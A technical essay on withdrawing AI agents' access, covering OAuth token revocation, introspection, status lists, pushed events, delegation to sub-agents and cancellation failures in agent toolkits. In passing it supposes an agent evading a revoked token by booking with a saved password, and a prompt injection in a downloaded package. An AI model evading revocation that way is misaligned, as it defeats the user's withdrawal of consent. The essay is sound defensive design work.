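An agent can perform many operations even in 40 seconds. Parakhin (2026) points out in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that the number of unauthorized operations grows with both the agent's speed $v$ and the token's lifetime $L$, reaching $v \times L$ at worst. In 60 seconds, a person making one request a second could make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second could make 6,000.

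Parakhin proposes credentials that work only a fixed number of times, $n$. After that, the agent needs a new one, which the server refuses to issue if someone has revoked the permission. The agent can therefore perform at most $n$ operations with that credential after the revocation, however fast it is. South also favors such limits, arguing that time-based expiry suits fast agents poorly.

In Parakhin's simulation of a fast agent, a time limit allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations and a limit of 50 uses allowed 50. The simulated agent worked at a constant speed, so these results only confirm the arithmetic. In a more informative scenario with slower agents, a limit of 60 uses allowed about 32 unauthorized operations on average, slightly more than the 30 under a time limit. An agent that used its token twice a day could keep a 50-use token for 25 days. A credential should therefore have both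 limits and expire when it reaches either one.

Use limits also put more load on the server as agents speed up. With 50 uses per token, 2% of operations require a renewal, so a million agents making one call a second would need 20,000 renewals a second, about 70 times as many as with 60-minute tokens.

The number of operations doesn't measure harm either. One order can spend Maya's whole €600, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit. For a purchase, the natural limit is one operation. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of someone making repeated hotel reservations by replaying a token that stays valid for hours.

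Writing a one-use limit into a token is not enough to enforce it. Schrock (2026) notes in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token alone cannot enforce a budget shared between several copies of an agent. If Maya's program shows the same token to two hotels, each hotel sees it for the first time, so both have to check a single counter kept by the authorization server or the payment service. If the connection drops after the program sends an order, the counter should treat the token as used until somebody finds out whether the order went through. Otherwise, the program may retry and book a second room.

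### Ending access when the task ends

An agent often stops needing a permission long before the permission expires. *Lingering Authority* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a programming agent that needs to change one file for one step of its work. Twelve turns later, it can still change that file, and a malicious instruction hidden in a downloaded package could make it do so.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) treats such extra permissions as leases. An agent can hold read permission for up to 60 minutes but write permission for only 20, because writing is riskier. Holding a permission uses up a budget, which gives the agent a reason to return it early. If it doesn't, the issuer withdraws the permission when the lease expires or the budget runs out.

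The program's permission to book for Maya could end as soon as a hotel confirms a room, and its access to her calendar could end once the dates are entered. The hotel's confirmation is a better trigger than the program's report, because a misled program might keep reporting that it hasn't finished. Some tasks, such as watching for a cheaper room, have no natural end, so permission for them needs an expiry date. Ending a permission may not stop work already under way, because a service can still carry out a job it accepted earlier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses this problem.

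Sub-agents need a matching limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a rule that a permission passed to a sub-agent may not have a longer lifetime than the parent's. The rule has to apply to end times, not durations. If Maya's program gave its sub-agent a new 60-minute token at 09:40, both tokens would have the same duration, but the sub-agent's would expire at 10:40, ten minutes after the program's.

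### When the task outlasts the token

Short-lived access can expire before a long job is done. An agent that spends three hours comparing hotels will still be working when a 60-minute token expires, and a refund may take longer than the whole grant lasts. The agent can renew its access in the background or ask its principal to approve it again.

Renewing access in the background doesn't interrupt anyone, but it shows only that nobody has withdrawn the grant. Maya may have changed her plans and forgotten the program was still looking. Asking her again gives better evidence of what she wants, if she reads the request.

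While the agent waits for Maya's approval, it can continue with anything it already has permission for. South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that lets a program request approval through the authorization server. The server sends a notification to Maya's phone that briefly explains what the agent wants to do, and she can answer when it suits her. The agent can check for her answer at intervals, or the server can alert it when she has answered or send it the result directly.

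For routine work within the limits and dates Maya approved, renewing access in the background is better than asking her every hour, which would cause approval fatigue. The program should ask her before it continues past the end date or does anything she didn't originally allow. If she doesn't answer, the access should lapse.

A request for more time should also cover only the unfinished work. If a hotel still owes Maya a refund on 30 June, the program needs permission to pursue it, perhaps for another two weeks, but no longer needs to write to her calendar or spend €600.

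## Withdrawing an agent's access

Maya's end date of 30 June didn't help on 10 June, when she changed her mind. She had to withdraw the permission herself, and the hotel had to find out before it accepted an order. To leave the sub-agent aside for now, suppose that the travel program sends the 10:12 order itself. A withdrawal that works goes like this:

1. At 10:00, Maya opens the list of connected programs in her account at the authorization server and removes the travel program.
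2. The server marks her grant as ended and will no longer accept the program's refresh token.
3. If the server keeps track of access tokens, it also marks the one from 09:30 as revoked.
4. The hotel learns of the change, either by asking the server or because the server tells it.
5. At 10:12, the program presents its access token with the order, and the hotel returns an error.
6. The program tries its refresh token, the server rejects that too, and the program stops and tells Maya.

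OAuth uses the same error code for expired, revoked and malformed access tokens, so the program can't determine from the hotel's reply that Maya has revoked its access. An AI agent might try to get around the error by booking another way, perhaps with a saved password. The ordinary code around the language model should therefore end the task when the server rejects a refresh token.

### What the revocation standard requires

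The original OAuth standard gave programs no way to revoke a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published by the IETF as RFC 7009, added one. The program sends the token to a dedicated address at the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. Users don't make this request, but they may end a grant directly, as Maya did, using a method the standard leaves to each server.

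What happens next depends on which token the program sends.

| Token the program sends | What the server does with it | What happens to the other tokens and the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Must be able to revoke it | Should revoke the grant's access tokens too, if it can revoke access tokens at all; may end the grant |
| Access token | Should be able to revoke it | May revoke the refresh token; may end the grant |

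A server can therefore comply with the standard by canceling an access token but not the refresh token, which the program can use to get a new access token a second later. Some servers do more. According to Google's developer documentation, revoking an access token also revokes the matching refresh token, though the revocation may take some time to have full effect. Lodderstedt and colleagues anticipated this delay, since a revocation may reach some of a provider's servers before others.

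The server gives the same success reply whether it has just revoked a token or the token was already invalid. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume that the token still works and may try again later.

Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, object that this reply contains no details of what the server did, and that the program has to revoke tokens one at a time. They propose a request that names an agent and revokes all its tokens. The request could instead suspend the agent for a fixed period or remove only some of its scopes, so Maya could stop the booking and keep the calendar access. But a request that can disable an agent by name needs strict rules about who may send it, and the draft's security section is still blank. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, and its first version expired in October.

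### Disconnecting in the agent's own settings

Maya might instead have pressed "disconnect" inside the travel program. The program's operator controls what that button does. At best, the program would send its refresh token to the server for revocation. But it might send only the access token, just delete its own copies of the tokens, or send a revocation request that fails and never retry it. In all of these cases, the program's settings page could truthfully show that Maya's calendar is no longer connected.

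If the program only deletes its copies of the tokens, the grant remains valid at the server. This is harmless if no other copies exist, but a refresh token that was stolen or left in an old backup still works. Lodderstedt and colleagues wanted programs to revoke their tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls them, partly so that no grant would remain valid without the user's knowledge.

A compromised program may also ignore a request made with the disconnect button, and that is when withdrawing access matters most. Removing the program at the authorization server works even if the program ignores the request. It is still worth disconnecting in the program afterwards, so that it drops the task and doesn't ask for access again.

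### Tokens, grants and identities

Revoking an access token disables only that token, and the agent may be able to get another. Ending Maya's grant stops the agent from obtaining new tokens for her but doesn't affect its other users. Removing the agent's identity ends its access for all users once its existing tokens stop working.

GitHub, the code-hosting service, gives developers one command that deletes a single token and another that deletes a user's grant to an application, along with every token issued under that grant.

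Removing an identity is mainly a job for organizations. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) requires an organization retiring an agent to revoke the agent's identity, invalidate its tokens, securely erase its private keys, deal with any sensitive data it holds and withdraw any authority it has passed on. The organization has to invalidate tokens separately because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will still accept the token after somebody deletes the agent from a directory. The organization should mark the agent's registry entry as retired rather than delete it, since investigators may need it later.

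Companies can already remove employees' accounts from many services at once using SCIM, a standard for creating, changing and deleting accounts. South suggests using SCIM to manage company agents too.

None of these measures reverses what the agent has already done. If the program had booked the room at 09:55, Maya would have had to cancel the booking as well as revoke the permission, and the program's operator could still have a copy of her calendar.

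### Asking the server about each order

Whether the hotel learns of a revocation depends first on the type of token. If the token is only a reference, the hotel has to look it up at the authorization server and can learn of the revocation then. If the token contains the permission itself, the hotel may never contact the server, as Lodderstedt and colleagues point out.

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardized the question as RFC 7662. It works with both types of token.

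1. The hotel sends the token to the authorization server, together with credentials of its own.
2. The server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and unrevoked, and that this hotel is allowed to accept it.
3. The server replies that the token is active or inactive. For an active token, it may add the scope, the expiry time, the program's client ID and the user's identifier.
4. The hotel accepts or refuses the order.

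The delay is one network exchange, usually a fraction of a second, but the answer is only as accurate as the server's records. Richer requires a server to check for revocation if its tokens can be revoked, but lets each server define exactly what "active" means. If Maya's server ended her grant without canceling the access token, it could still report that token as active at 10:12.

Each request to the hotel causes another request to the server. The hotel can reduce this load by reusing the server's answer for a while, but it may then accept a revoked token until it checks again. Richer advises highly sensitive services to consider not reusing answers.

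Introspection also lets the server record where and when Maya's agent uses its token. When the server reports a token as inactive, it should give no reason, so the hotel can't tell whether Maya withdrew her permission or the token expired.

The hotel needs credentials because attackers could otherwise submit made-up tokens until they found one that worked. Credentials are easy to set up within one company, but an independent hotel that takes orders from agents all over the world would need an arrangement with every authorization server those agents use.

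If the server doesn't respond, the hotel has to choose between refusing legitimate orders and accepting ones it can't check. The Coalition for Secure AI says the gateways controlling highly capable agents must refuse, with a fallback such as referring the action to a person. The hotel could hold a room for Maya without charging her until the server responds.

### Reading a published status list

The hotel can check the status of many tokens by downloading one status list. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes an array in which each token has a numbered position. In the simplest version, each position holds one bit, which is 0 if the token is valid and 1 if it is invalid. With two bits per position, the list can also mark a token as suspended.

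1. When the authorization server issues the program's token, it writes the list's web address and the token's position into it.
2. The hotel checks the token's signature and expiry time. If either is wrong, it rejects the token without consulting the list.
3. It downloads the list, or uses a copy that is still fresh enough, and checks the list's own signature and expiry time.
4. It looks up the token's position and refuses the order if the value there is 1.

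A list of statuses for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes at one bit per token, and less after compression if the server has revoked few of them. A booking site that receives 10,000 requests in 15 minutes could download one such list instead of making 10,000 introspection requests. For a small hotel with three orders a day, introspection is less work.

A withdrawal may take effect late, because the hotel may be using an old copy of a list that was already slightly out of date when it arrived. The server can state how long to keep a copy before checking for a new one, and when the list expires. The hotel can count the time until its next check from when it downloaded the list or from when the server issued it. Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download, since this spreads requests out, but counting from the issue time gives fresher information.

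Status lists protect privacy better than introspection. The server sees that the hotel downloaded a list covering perhaps a million tokens, but not which token it looked up. If another company hosts the list, the server need not see the hotel's request. A dishonest server could defeat this protection by giving every token its own list, though a service that handles many tokens would probably notice. The hotel could also save the position of Maya's token in the list and keep checking it after her stay. Two hotels that received the same token could use its position to match their records.

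A short network failure does little harm, since the hotel can keep using its copy of the list until it expires. After that, the hotel should reject tokens whose status it can't check. The standard was nearly finished in November 2026, when it was in the editing queue for publication as an RFC.

### Receiving a pushed event

The authorization server can also notify the hotel of a withdrawal without waiting for the hotel to check. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2025) defines how a "transmitter", here the authorization server, sends notices of security events to a "receiver", here the hotel.

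1. The hotel asks the server to create a stream and lists the types of event it wants.
2. The server replies with the types it will send.
3. Unless the server includes everyone by default, the hotel names the people, or other subjects, that it wants to hear about.
4. When something happens to one of them, the server sends a signed message, or the hotel collects waiting messages at intervals.

Pushed events can arrive within seconds and need no traffic about tokens that are still valid. But the hotel must have asked for events about Maya before 10:00. If it first hears of her when the order arrives at 10:12, it will have missed the event. Sending every hotel the events about every user would solve this but severely harm privacy. Pushed events suit her calendar provider better, because she has been its user for years. Even there, the provider must reveal to the authorization server which users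 it is interested in, and it receives news of changes that may have nothing to do with it.

The messages come from a companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), which defines eight types, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a changed statement in a token. None of them specifically reports that a user has ended an OAuth grant. The closest is the revoked session, but the server would have to identify the program's session precisely, because if the message named only Maya, the hotel might log her out of its website as well. Google's Cross-Account Protection service does send a "token revoked" event, but to the program that held the token.

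The hotel may not notice when a stream breaks, because silence could also mean that nobody has revoked anything. It can request a test message to check. The stream may also have an inactivity limit, after which the server can pause, disable or delete it. Under the push method, receiving messages doesn't count as activity, so the hotel has to contact the server's management service from time to time to keep the stream open. The OpenID Foundation's *openid/sharedsignals* (2025), a working-group issue, explains that a paused stream stores events for later while a disabled one doesn't. If the stream was disabled at 10:00, turning it back on at 10:05 wouldn't deliver the notice of Maya's withdrawal.

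The underlying methods for sending and collecting messages became RFCs in 2020, according to the IETF's *Delivery RFCs just published* (2020). The framework and CAEP are also finished, and were approved on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. The minimum that products must support to work together is still unsettled. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers this for revoked sessions and changed credentials. It was due for a final vote this autumn, but the working group decided on 15 September to revise it and restart the review, as the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records.

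### Sending the service a command

A CAEP event notifies a service of a change, and the service chooses how to respond. *OpenID Provider Commands* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) instead lets the provider that handles a user's login instruct the service to act on the user's account at that service. The provider sends a request naming the account and a command, such as suspend, reactivate, archive or delete, and the service carries out the command and replies.

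As with events, the delay can be just seconds, and the provider makes one call to each service per change. The provider learns little new, because it already knows where the user signs in. If a call fails, the provider gets no reply and can try again, but the service keeps accepting the account in the meantime.

Commands work well when a company needs to shut down an agent that has its own accounts at several services, but they are poorly suited to Maya's request. If the program deals with the hotel only through her account, suspending that account would lock her out too. If she has no account there, the provider has nothing to suspend. The Commands specification was still a draft in September 2025.

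### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

The time for which a hotel may still accept a token after its principal withdraws permission is

$$E = \min(R,\; D + C),$$

where $R$ is the token's remaining life, $D$ is the notice delay (the time until the news reaches the hotel or is available to it), and $C$ is the further time for which the hotel relies on an older answer. The formula takes the smaller value because the hotel will reject an expired token even if it has heard nothing.

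Maya's token had 30 minutes left at 10:00, so $R = 30$. Suppose the server issues a new status list every 15 minutes, at 09:50 and 10:05, and the hotel downloads the 09:50 list at 09:58. The revocation first appears in the 10:05 list, so $D = 5$. The hotel keeps its old copy for 15 minutes, until 10:13, so $C = 8$. The exposure is therefore 13 minutes, and the order at 10:12 still goes through.

| How the hotel checks | $D$ (minutes) | $C$ (minutes) | Exposure (minutes) | Order at 10:12 |
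|---|---|---|---|---|
| It checks only the signature and expiry time | No notice | – | 30 | Accepted |
| Introspection for every order | About 0 | 0 | About 0 | Refused |
| Status list, kept for 15 minutes from download | 5 | 8 | 13 | Accepted |
| Status list, kept for 15 minutes from issue | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refused |
| Pushed event, delivered at once | About 0 | 0 | About 0 | Refused |
| Pushed event, stream paused until 10:20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | Accepted |

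The exposure under the status list could last almost 30 minutes if Maya withdraws access just after the server issues one list and the hotel downloads that list just before the next one appears.

The formula also holds only if the server has ended the grant. If the server has canceled only the access token, the program can obtain another, and the exposure may last until 30 June. Shorter-lived tokens reduce $R$ whichever method the hotel uses, but the program must renew them more often.

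For an order that costs hundreds of euros, the hotel should make a new introspection request rather than reuse an old answer. The extra request is a minor burden compared with a disputed booking. A status list is good enough for frequent, low-risk requests, such as checking whether a room is available.

### Two thefts of agents' tokens

The formula starts counting when somebody withdraws permission. In two recent breaches, much of the damage happened before anyone did.

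Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to customer records in services such as Salesforce. According to its owner, Salesloft, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' connections to other services. The intruder used the tokens to copy data from those customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August.

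That revocation covered only Salesforce. Google announced on 28 August that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of company accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Each service has to cancel the tokens issued by its own authorization server, so a customer who had connected Drift to five services had to check all five.

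Vercel, a web hosting company, disclosed the second breach in April 2026. One of its employees had signed up for Context.ai's AI office product with a work Google account and, according to Context.ai, chosen "Allow All" when the product asked for permissions. In March, Context.ai had found an intruder in its cloud systems and shut those systems down. It later learned that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel says the attacker took over the employee's account there and then read some customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys for other services.

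Judging by the theft in March and the disclosure on 19 April, the token may have worked for several weeks. Shutting down Context.ai's servers could not cancel a token that the intruder had already copied, so Google had to stop accepting it. Vercel published the client ID of Context.ai's application so that other companies could look for the application in their Google accounts and remove it.

Neither intruder needed a password to use the stolen tokens. Changing the password is the usual advice after a break-in, but whether that cancels existing tokens depends on the service. According to Google's documentation, it cancels refresh tokens that include access to Gmail, so it might have stopped the theft of email through Drift. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra, tokens held by applications that run on a company's own servers, as many AI agents do, remain valid after a user changes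 her password.

A new password, or even a revoked token, would also not have protected the secrets that the intruders had already copied. The Drift intruder searched the stolen records for cloud keys and passwords, and the affected companies had to replace any that it might have found. Vercel told customers to replace exposed environment variables too, and warned that deleting a project would not be enough. A database key, for example, keeps working after the project that stored it is deleted.

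### Where consumers can withdraw access

AI assistants and account providers both have pages for withdrawing access, but the pages control different things. Menu names change often, and these descriptions match the menus as of late 2025.

| Where the user goes | What she can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude settings | Disconnect an outside service, such as a calendar | The grant at that service, unless the assistant's company also revokes it |
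| Gemini settings | Switch off a connected app | Access by other companies' assistants to the same account |
| Google Account | Delete a program's connection to the account | Data that the program has already copied |
| Microsoft account | Remove the permissions of an app or service | An access token that works until it expires |
| GitHub settings | Revoke an application's authorization, including its tokens | Keys that the user created and gave to the application separately |
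| Apple Account | Stop using Sign in with Apple for an app | The app's access to accounts at other companies |

The account provider's page is the better place to start, for the reasons that applied to Maya's travel program. It also shows connections the user has forgotten, including those to assistants she no longer uses. But it usually lists programs, not tasks, so if Maya uses one assistant to book hotels and manage her meetings, removing it from her Google Account will stop both. She may be able to give it narrower access afterwards, but she will have to go through the consent screen again.

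Some agents don't appear on these pages. When Dots signs in to a website with a login from Maya's password manager, the website has no OAuth grant for her to revoke. She has to stop the agent's access to the password manager, sign out of the agent's session at the website, and change the password if the agent or its operator could have kept it. Many websites let users sign out of every device at once, which is inconvenient but avoids guessing which session belongs to the agent. If she has also given the agent a way to pay, she needs to cancel that separately with the payment service or her bank.

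## Revocation after an agent has passed work on

By the time Maya withdrew her permission at 10:00, the travel program had handed the booking to a sub-agent. Canceling the program's token may not stop the order. The sub-agent may have a separate credential that still works. It may also have sent the order to another company before 10:00, where the order is now waiting in a queue and the software won't check the credential again. Zhou and Zhang describe both problems, noting that a sub-agent can continue after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that a message may still be waiting to go out when somebody withdraws the approval behind it.

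Narrowing the authority at each handover, which engineers call attenuation, is safer than passing on a copy of the same token. If the program had given the sub-agent a copy of its own token, revocation would be easier because both would lose access together. But the sub-agent could then write to Maya's calendar, which it doesn't need to do, and the hotel couldn't tell the sub-agent from the program. To narrow the authority, the program can ask the authorization server for a token with fewer permissions, or add restrictions to its own credential without contacting the server.

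### Asking the server for a smaller token

The first method is token exchange, the purpose of the standard that also defines the "act" claim.

1. At 09:40, the program sends its access token to the authorization server and names the service and scope that the sub-agent needs. It can attach a second token that identifies the sub-agent.
2. The server checks the tokens and applies its own policy.
3. The server issues a new token. This one might allow a single booking of up to €600 and no access to the calendar.

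The program should ask for a separate token for each job, because a request that lists several scopes and services covers every scope at every service. For example, a request for "read" and "write" at the calendar and the hotel covers all four combinations.

South considers token exchange a good fit where one server manages everything, because that server sets the policy and can revoke tokens more simply. The drawback is that each handover requires an extra request to the server.

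Revocation is simpler only if the server records where each token came from. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. They accept that a server may want to extend a revocation to the new token, but the standard leaves this to each implementation. If the server recorded the sub-agent's token under Maya's grant, it can cancel both tokens at 10:00. Without that record, it could still report the sub-agent's token as active at 10:12, and the hotel would accept the order even after checking the token.

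A refresh token would make this worse. Servers don't usually issue one in an exchange, but Jones and colleagues allow it when a program needs access after the original credential stops working. A sub-agent with its own refresh token could keep renewing its access long after the travel program had lost access.

### Adding restrictions offline

The second method uses credentials called macaroons. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them in *Macaroons* (2014) so that any holder can narrow a macaroon's authority without help from anyone else. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key and the message can recompute the code, but can't use the code to work out the key.

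Suppose that the hotel issues the travel program a macaroon for Maya's booking.

1. The hotel chooses a random identifier, $id$, and computes a signature using a secret key, $K$. It gives the program the identifier and the signature:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, id)$$

2. The program writes a restriction, $c$, such as "total at most €540". It uses the first signature as the key for a second one:

$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c)$$

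3. The program gives the sub-agent $id$, $c$ and $s_1$, but keeps $s_0$ to itself.
4. The sub-agent presents all three with its order. The hotel starts from $K$, recomputes both signatures and compares the second with $s_1$. If they match, it checks that the order costs no more than €540.

The sub-agent can't remove the restriction, because it would have to present $s_0$, which it can't work out from $s_1$. It can add another restriction by using $s_1$ as the next key. Authority therefore can't grow as agents pass it on, whereas in a token exchange the narrowing depends on the server's policy. Neither method forces the program to narrow the authority it passes on. For example, it could hand over its own macaroon unchanged.

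The hotel takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so it doesn't know which copies exist. The program could make a different copy for each of ten sub-agents, and each sub-agent could make more. The hotel would learn of a copy only when somebody used it. It can disable every copy at once by refusing the identifier, but this also cuts off the program. If the program dismisses only one of its sub-agents, the hotel may have to block a copy it has never seen.

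Only the hotel can check this macaroon, because only the hotel has $K$. Biscuits, a newer format, also allow offline narrowing but use public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check them. This is useful for a trip that involves several companies, but each company then has to find out about a revocation.

South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved" because there is no clear way to pass a withdrawal down a chain of offline tokens. Birgisson and colleagues are more optimistic, because macaroons take so little computation to create that each can expire within seconds, and a restriction can require a fresh proof from another service. The hotel could have added the restriction "only with a proof, less than a minute old, that Maya's permission is still in force". Every copy would inherit it, and soon after 10:00 the sub-agent would no longer have a valid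 proof.

However, the sub-agent would then need to contact a server shortly before each order, which offline tokens were supposed to avoid. Narrowing a token offline can save a server request when one agent hands work to another, but prompt revocation still requires a check when the sub-agent acts. For a single order worth hundreds of euros, the program may as well use token exchange. Macaroons make more sense for a large team of short-lived sub-agents that only compare prices. Zhou and Zhang note that CAPMAS, which chooses permissions from the wording of a request, uses macaroons to narrow authority within teams of agents.

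### Cutting off a whole branch

In the draft by Chen and Su, a request to revoke all of an agent's tokens can also cover every sub-agent below it. Chen and Su call this cascade revocation. The request includes a reason and a "cascade depth", where 0 covers only the named agent and −1 covers every level below it. In their example, an administrator revokes an agent that has behaved strangely. The server also revokes three sub-agents, for a total of 15 tokens, and sends 15 event notices. It then replies with a list of the affected agents, any failures and a reference to an entry in its audit log.

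The server can do this only if it has a record of which agent passed work to which, and the draft doesn't define how it gets this information. A server that issued sub-agents' tokens by exchange could keep a record, but that record would not cover offline copies or sub-agents that got their tokens from another company's server.

The request also has no field for the principal, so it would work for Maya's withdrawal only if the travel program used a separate identifier for her.

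### A sub-agent with two principals

Even with complete records, revoking a whole branch can stop work that somebody else has authorized. Suppose the booking sub-agent also works for Tom, whose own assistant asked it to find him a room in Lisbon. The sub-agent has passed the payments for both customers to a payment agent. If Maya changes her mind and the server revokes everything below her travel program, it disables both agents, and Tom loses his booking.

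Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent keep its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a principal. Let $G$ be the network of delegations, and let $\text{reach}(G)$ be the agents that such a chain connects to a principal. If somebody withdraws the delegation $e$, the agents that should lose authority are

$$T = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

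meaning those with a chain before the withdrawal but none afterwards. When Maya withdraws her delegation to the travel program, the program loses its authority. The sub-agent and the payment agent keep theirs, because the chain from Tom is intact.

Tom's permission lets the sub-agent spend his money on his room, but it must not keep Maya's order in force. The server therefore has to apply the rule to each permission separately. Only one chain led to the permission to spend Maya's €600, and she has broken it.

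When delegations are withdrawn at the same time, the server has to remove all of them before it looks for surviving chains. Suppose that Maya and Tom had both authorized the sub-agent to book the same shared room, and both withdraw at 10:00. If the server checks each withdrawal separately, it finds that the other person's chain still supports the booking, and it leaves the sub-agent in place although neither of them wants the room. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 sets of simultaneous withdrawals on random networks, and handling the withdrawals one at a time missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

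The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and examined 1,960 possible withdrawals. Cutting off the whole branch revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. Cutting off only the agents run by one company was right in just 49.0%, because it missed sub-agents that belonged to other companies. VERA was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers defined "right" by VERA's own rule. They also designed the workflows.

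Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from 28 third-party LangGraph applications, 31 contained a step with more than one parent. Some of those links may only show the order in which steps run, without delegating any authority, but agents are evidently shared often enough that cutting off whole branches would cause problems.

VERA is fast enough to be practical. It took about 2 milliseconds to work out which agents should lose authority in a network of 2,000, and a service could check the signed evidence in about half a second. The design relies on each agent's operator to sign a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and it doesn't cover how quickly news of a withdrawal travels. Its rule also assumes that either principal's permission is enough. If the shared room needed approval from both Maya and Tom, the sub-agent should stop as soon as one of them withdrew.

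### When a canceled task keeps running

Deciding which agents have lost their authority doesn't stop the work they have already started. The obvious next step is for the travel program to send the sub-agent a command to cancel the task. Two widely used protocols have such a command. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents give one another tasks.

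Neither A2A nor MCP guarantees that cancelling a task will stop the work. Under A2A, the receiving agent tries to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed" (quoted in *Airlock*, 2026). A2A also has no command to cancel every task at once, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, MCP treats cancellation as an "eventually consistent" change to the task's status, so the recorded status may not match the actual work for a while. A cancellation can arrive just as the hotel confirms the room, and no protocol can take back a confirmation already sent.

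An experiment in *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) shows how large the disagreement can be. Nexus is a platform for running agents. The test used 24 tasks, each with 12 stages. At each stage, the task waited 200 milliseconds and added a line to a file. The researchers requested cancellation after the third line.

| | Tasks that checked for cancellation before each stage | Tasks that never checked |
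|---|---|---|
| Stages completed | 3 | 12 |
| Stages completed after the platform answered the cancellation request | 0 | 8 or 9 |
| Final status | Canceled | Canceled |
| Charge to the customer | None | None |

The unchecked tasks behaved as expected, since code that never checks for cancellation can't respond to it. The last two rows matter more to someone in Maya's position, because a status of "canceled" and a bill of zero would both have suggested that the work had stopped, even though every stage had run.

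*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) reported similar failures in six toolkits that developers use to build agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan's small test programs used no language model, so the failures came from the toolkits' own code. In all six, with at least some kinds of tool, an action could still take effect after the cancellation appeared to have succeeded. In three, actions took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete.

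Requests for human approval failed too. Five of the toolkits can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause, so a person who rejected the request would have been too late to stop it. Khan confirmed this by running 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with a paused action took effect before the decision, and none of the actions scheduled for later steps did.

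It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. The problem occurs only when a model proposes the two actions together. Models did so in up to 14% of runs on tasks Khan wrote for the purpose, but on a more realistic customer service benchmark they made changes one at a time. The models in the first test were also fairly old, including GPT-4o. The cancellation failures don't depend on what a model proposes, and Khan found public bug reports of them from real users.

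Later versions have the same weakness. By November, according to *Airlock*, OpenAI's toolkit still couldn't stop a tool that occupies its thread until it finishes, and CrewAI had no cancel command, only limits on time and steps.

Khan recommends routing every action through a gate outside the toolkit. Once someone cancels a run, the gate blocks that run's actions, whatever the agent's own software is doing. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure and added about a millisecond to each change. It cannot stop actions that reach the outside world by another route.

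### Making sure that nothing is left

Maya wants to know when she can safely assume that nothing more will happen under her old permission. Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang describe a protocol for establishing this in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. The goal, which they call "quiescence", is that no listed service can accept anything new under the withdrawn permission and that somebody has accounted for everything accepted before.

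1. **Retire the authority.** The authorization server permanently records that this version of Maya's permission has ended. From then on, nobody can use it to issue, pass on or enlarge any other authority. The server also fixes a list of the services it has to ask, and a list of the handovers already under way.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Every task, queued message, timer and credential carries a record of the permission behind it. If Tom's permission would also be sufficient by itself for a particular job, the job may continue, but only after a fresh decision that moves it to his permission without widening it.
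3. **Block new effects at each provider.** Each service that could act, such as the hotel, installs a block against the old permission. It refuses every order that reaches it after the block. For each order that it accepted before the block, it signs a receipt.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each handover between services has a unique number. The receiving service must show that it accepted the message as part of a known job, that its block refused the message, or that the message expired.
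5. **Report the result.** The services sign their reports, and a separate program combines them into one of three verdicts.

Step 3 is needed because retiring the permission only stops the authority from spreading, and the sub-agent already has what it needs to place an order. Step 4 deals with orders in transit, which accurate reports can miss. A booking service could report an empty queue just after sending an order, and the hotel could report that it had no orders just before receiving it.

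The verdict is "quiescent" if every service has reported, every block is in place and every message has an explanation. It is "not quiescent" if there is evidence of unfinished work, such as a task that is still running. It is "indeterminate" if there is no such evidence but a report is missing or contradictory. The program never reports either of the last two as a success when time runs out. In this respect, the protocol is less misleading than a status field that reads "canceled" whatever the sub-agent is doing.

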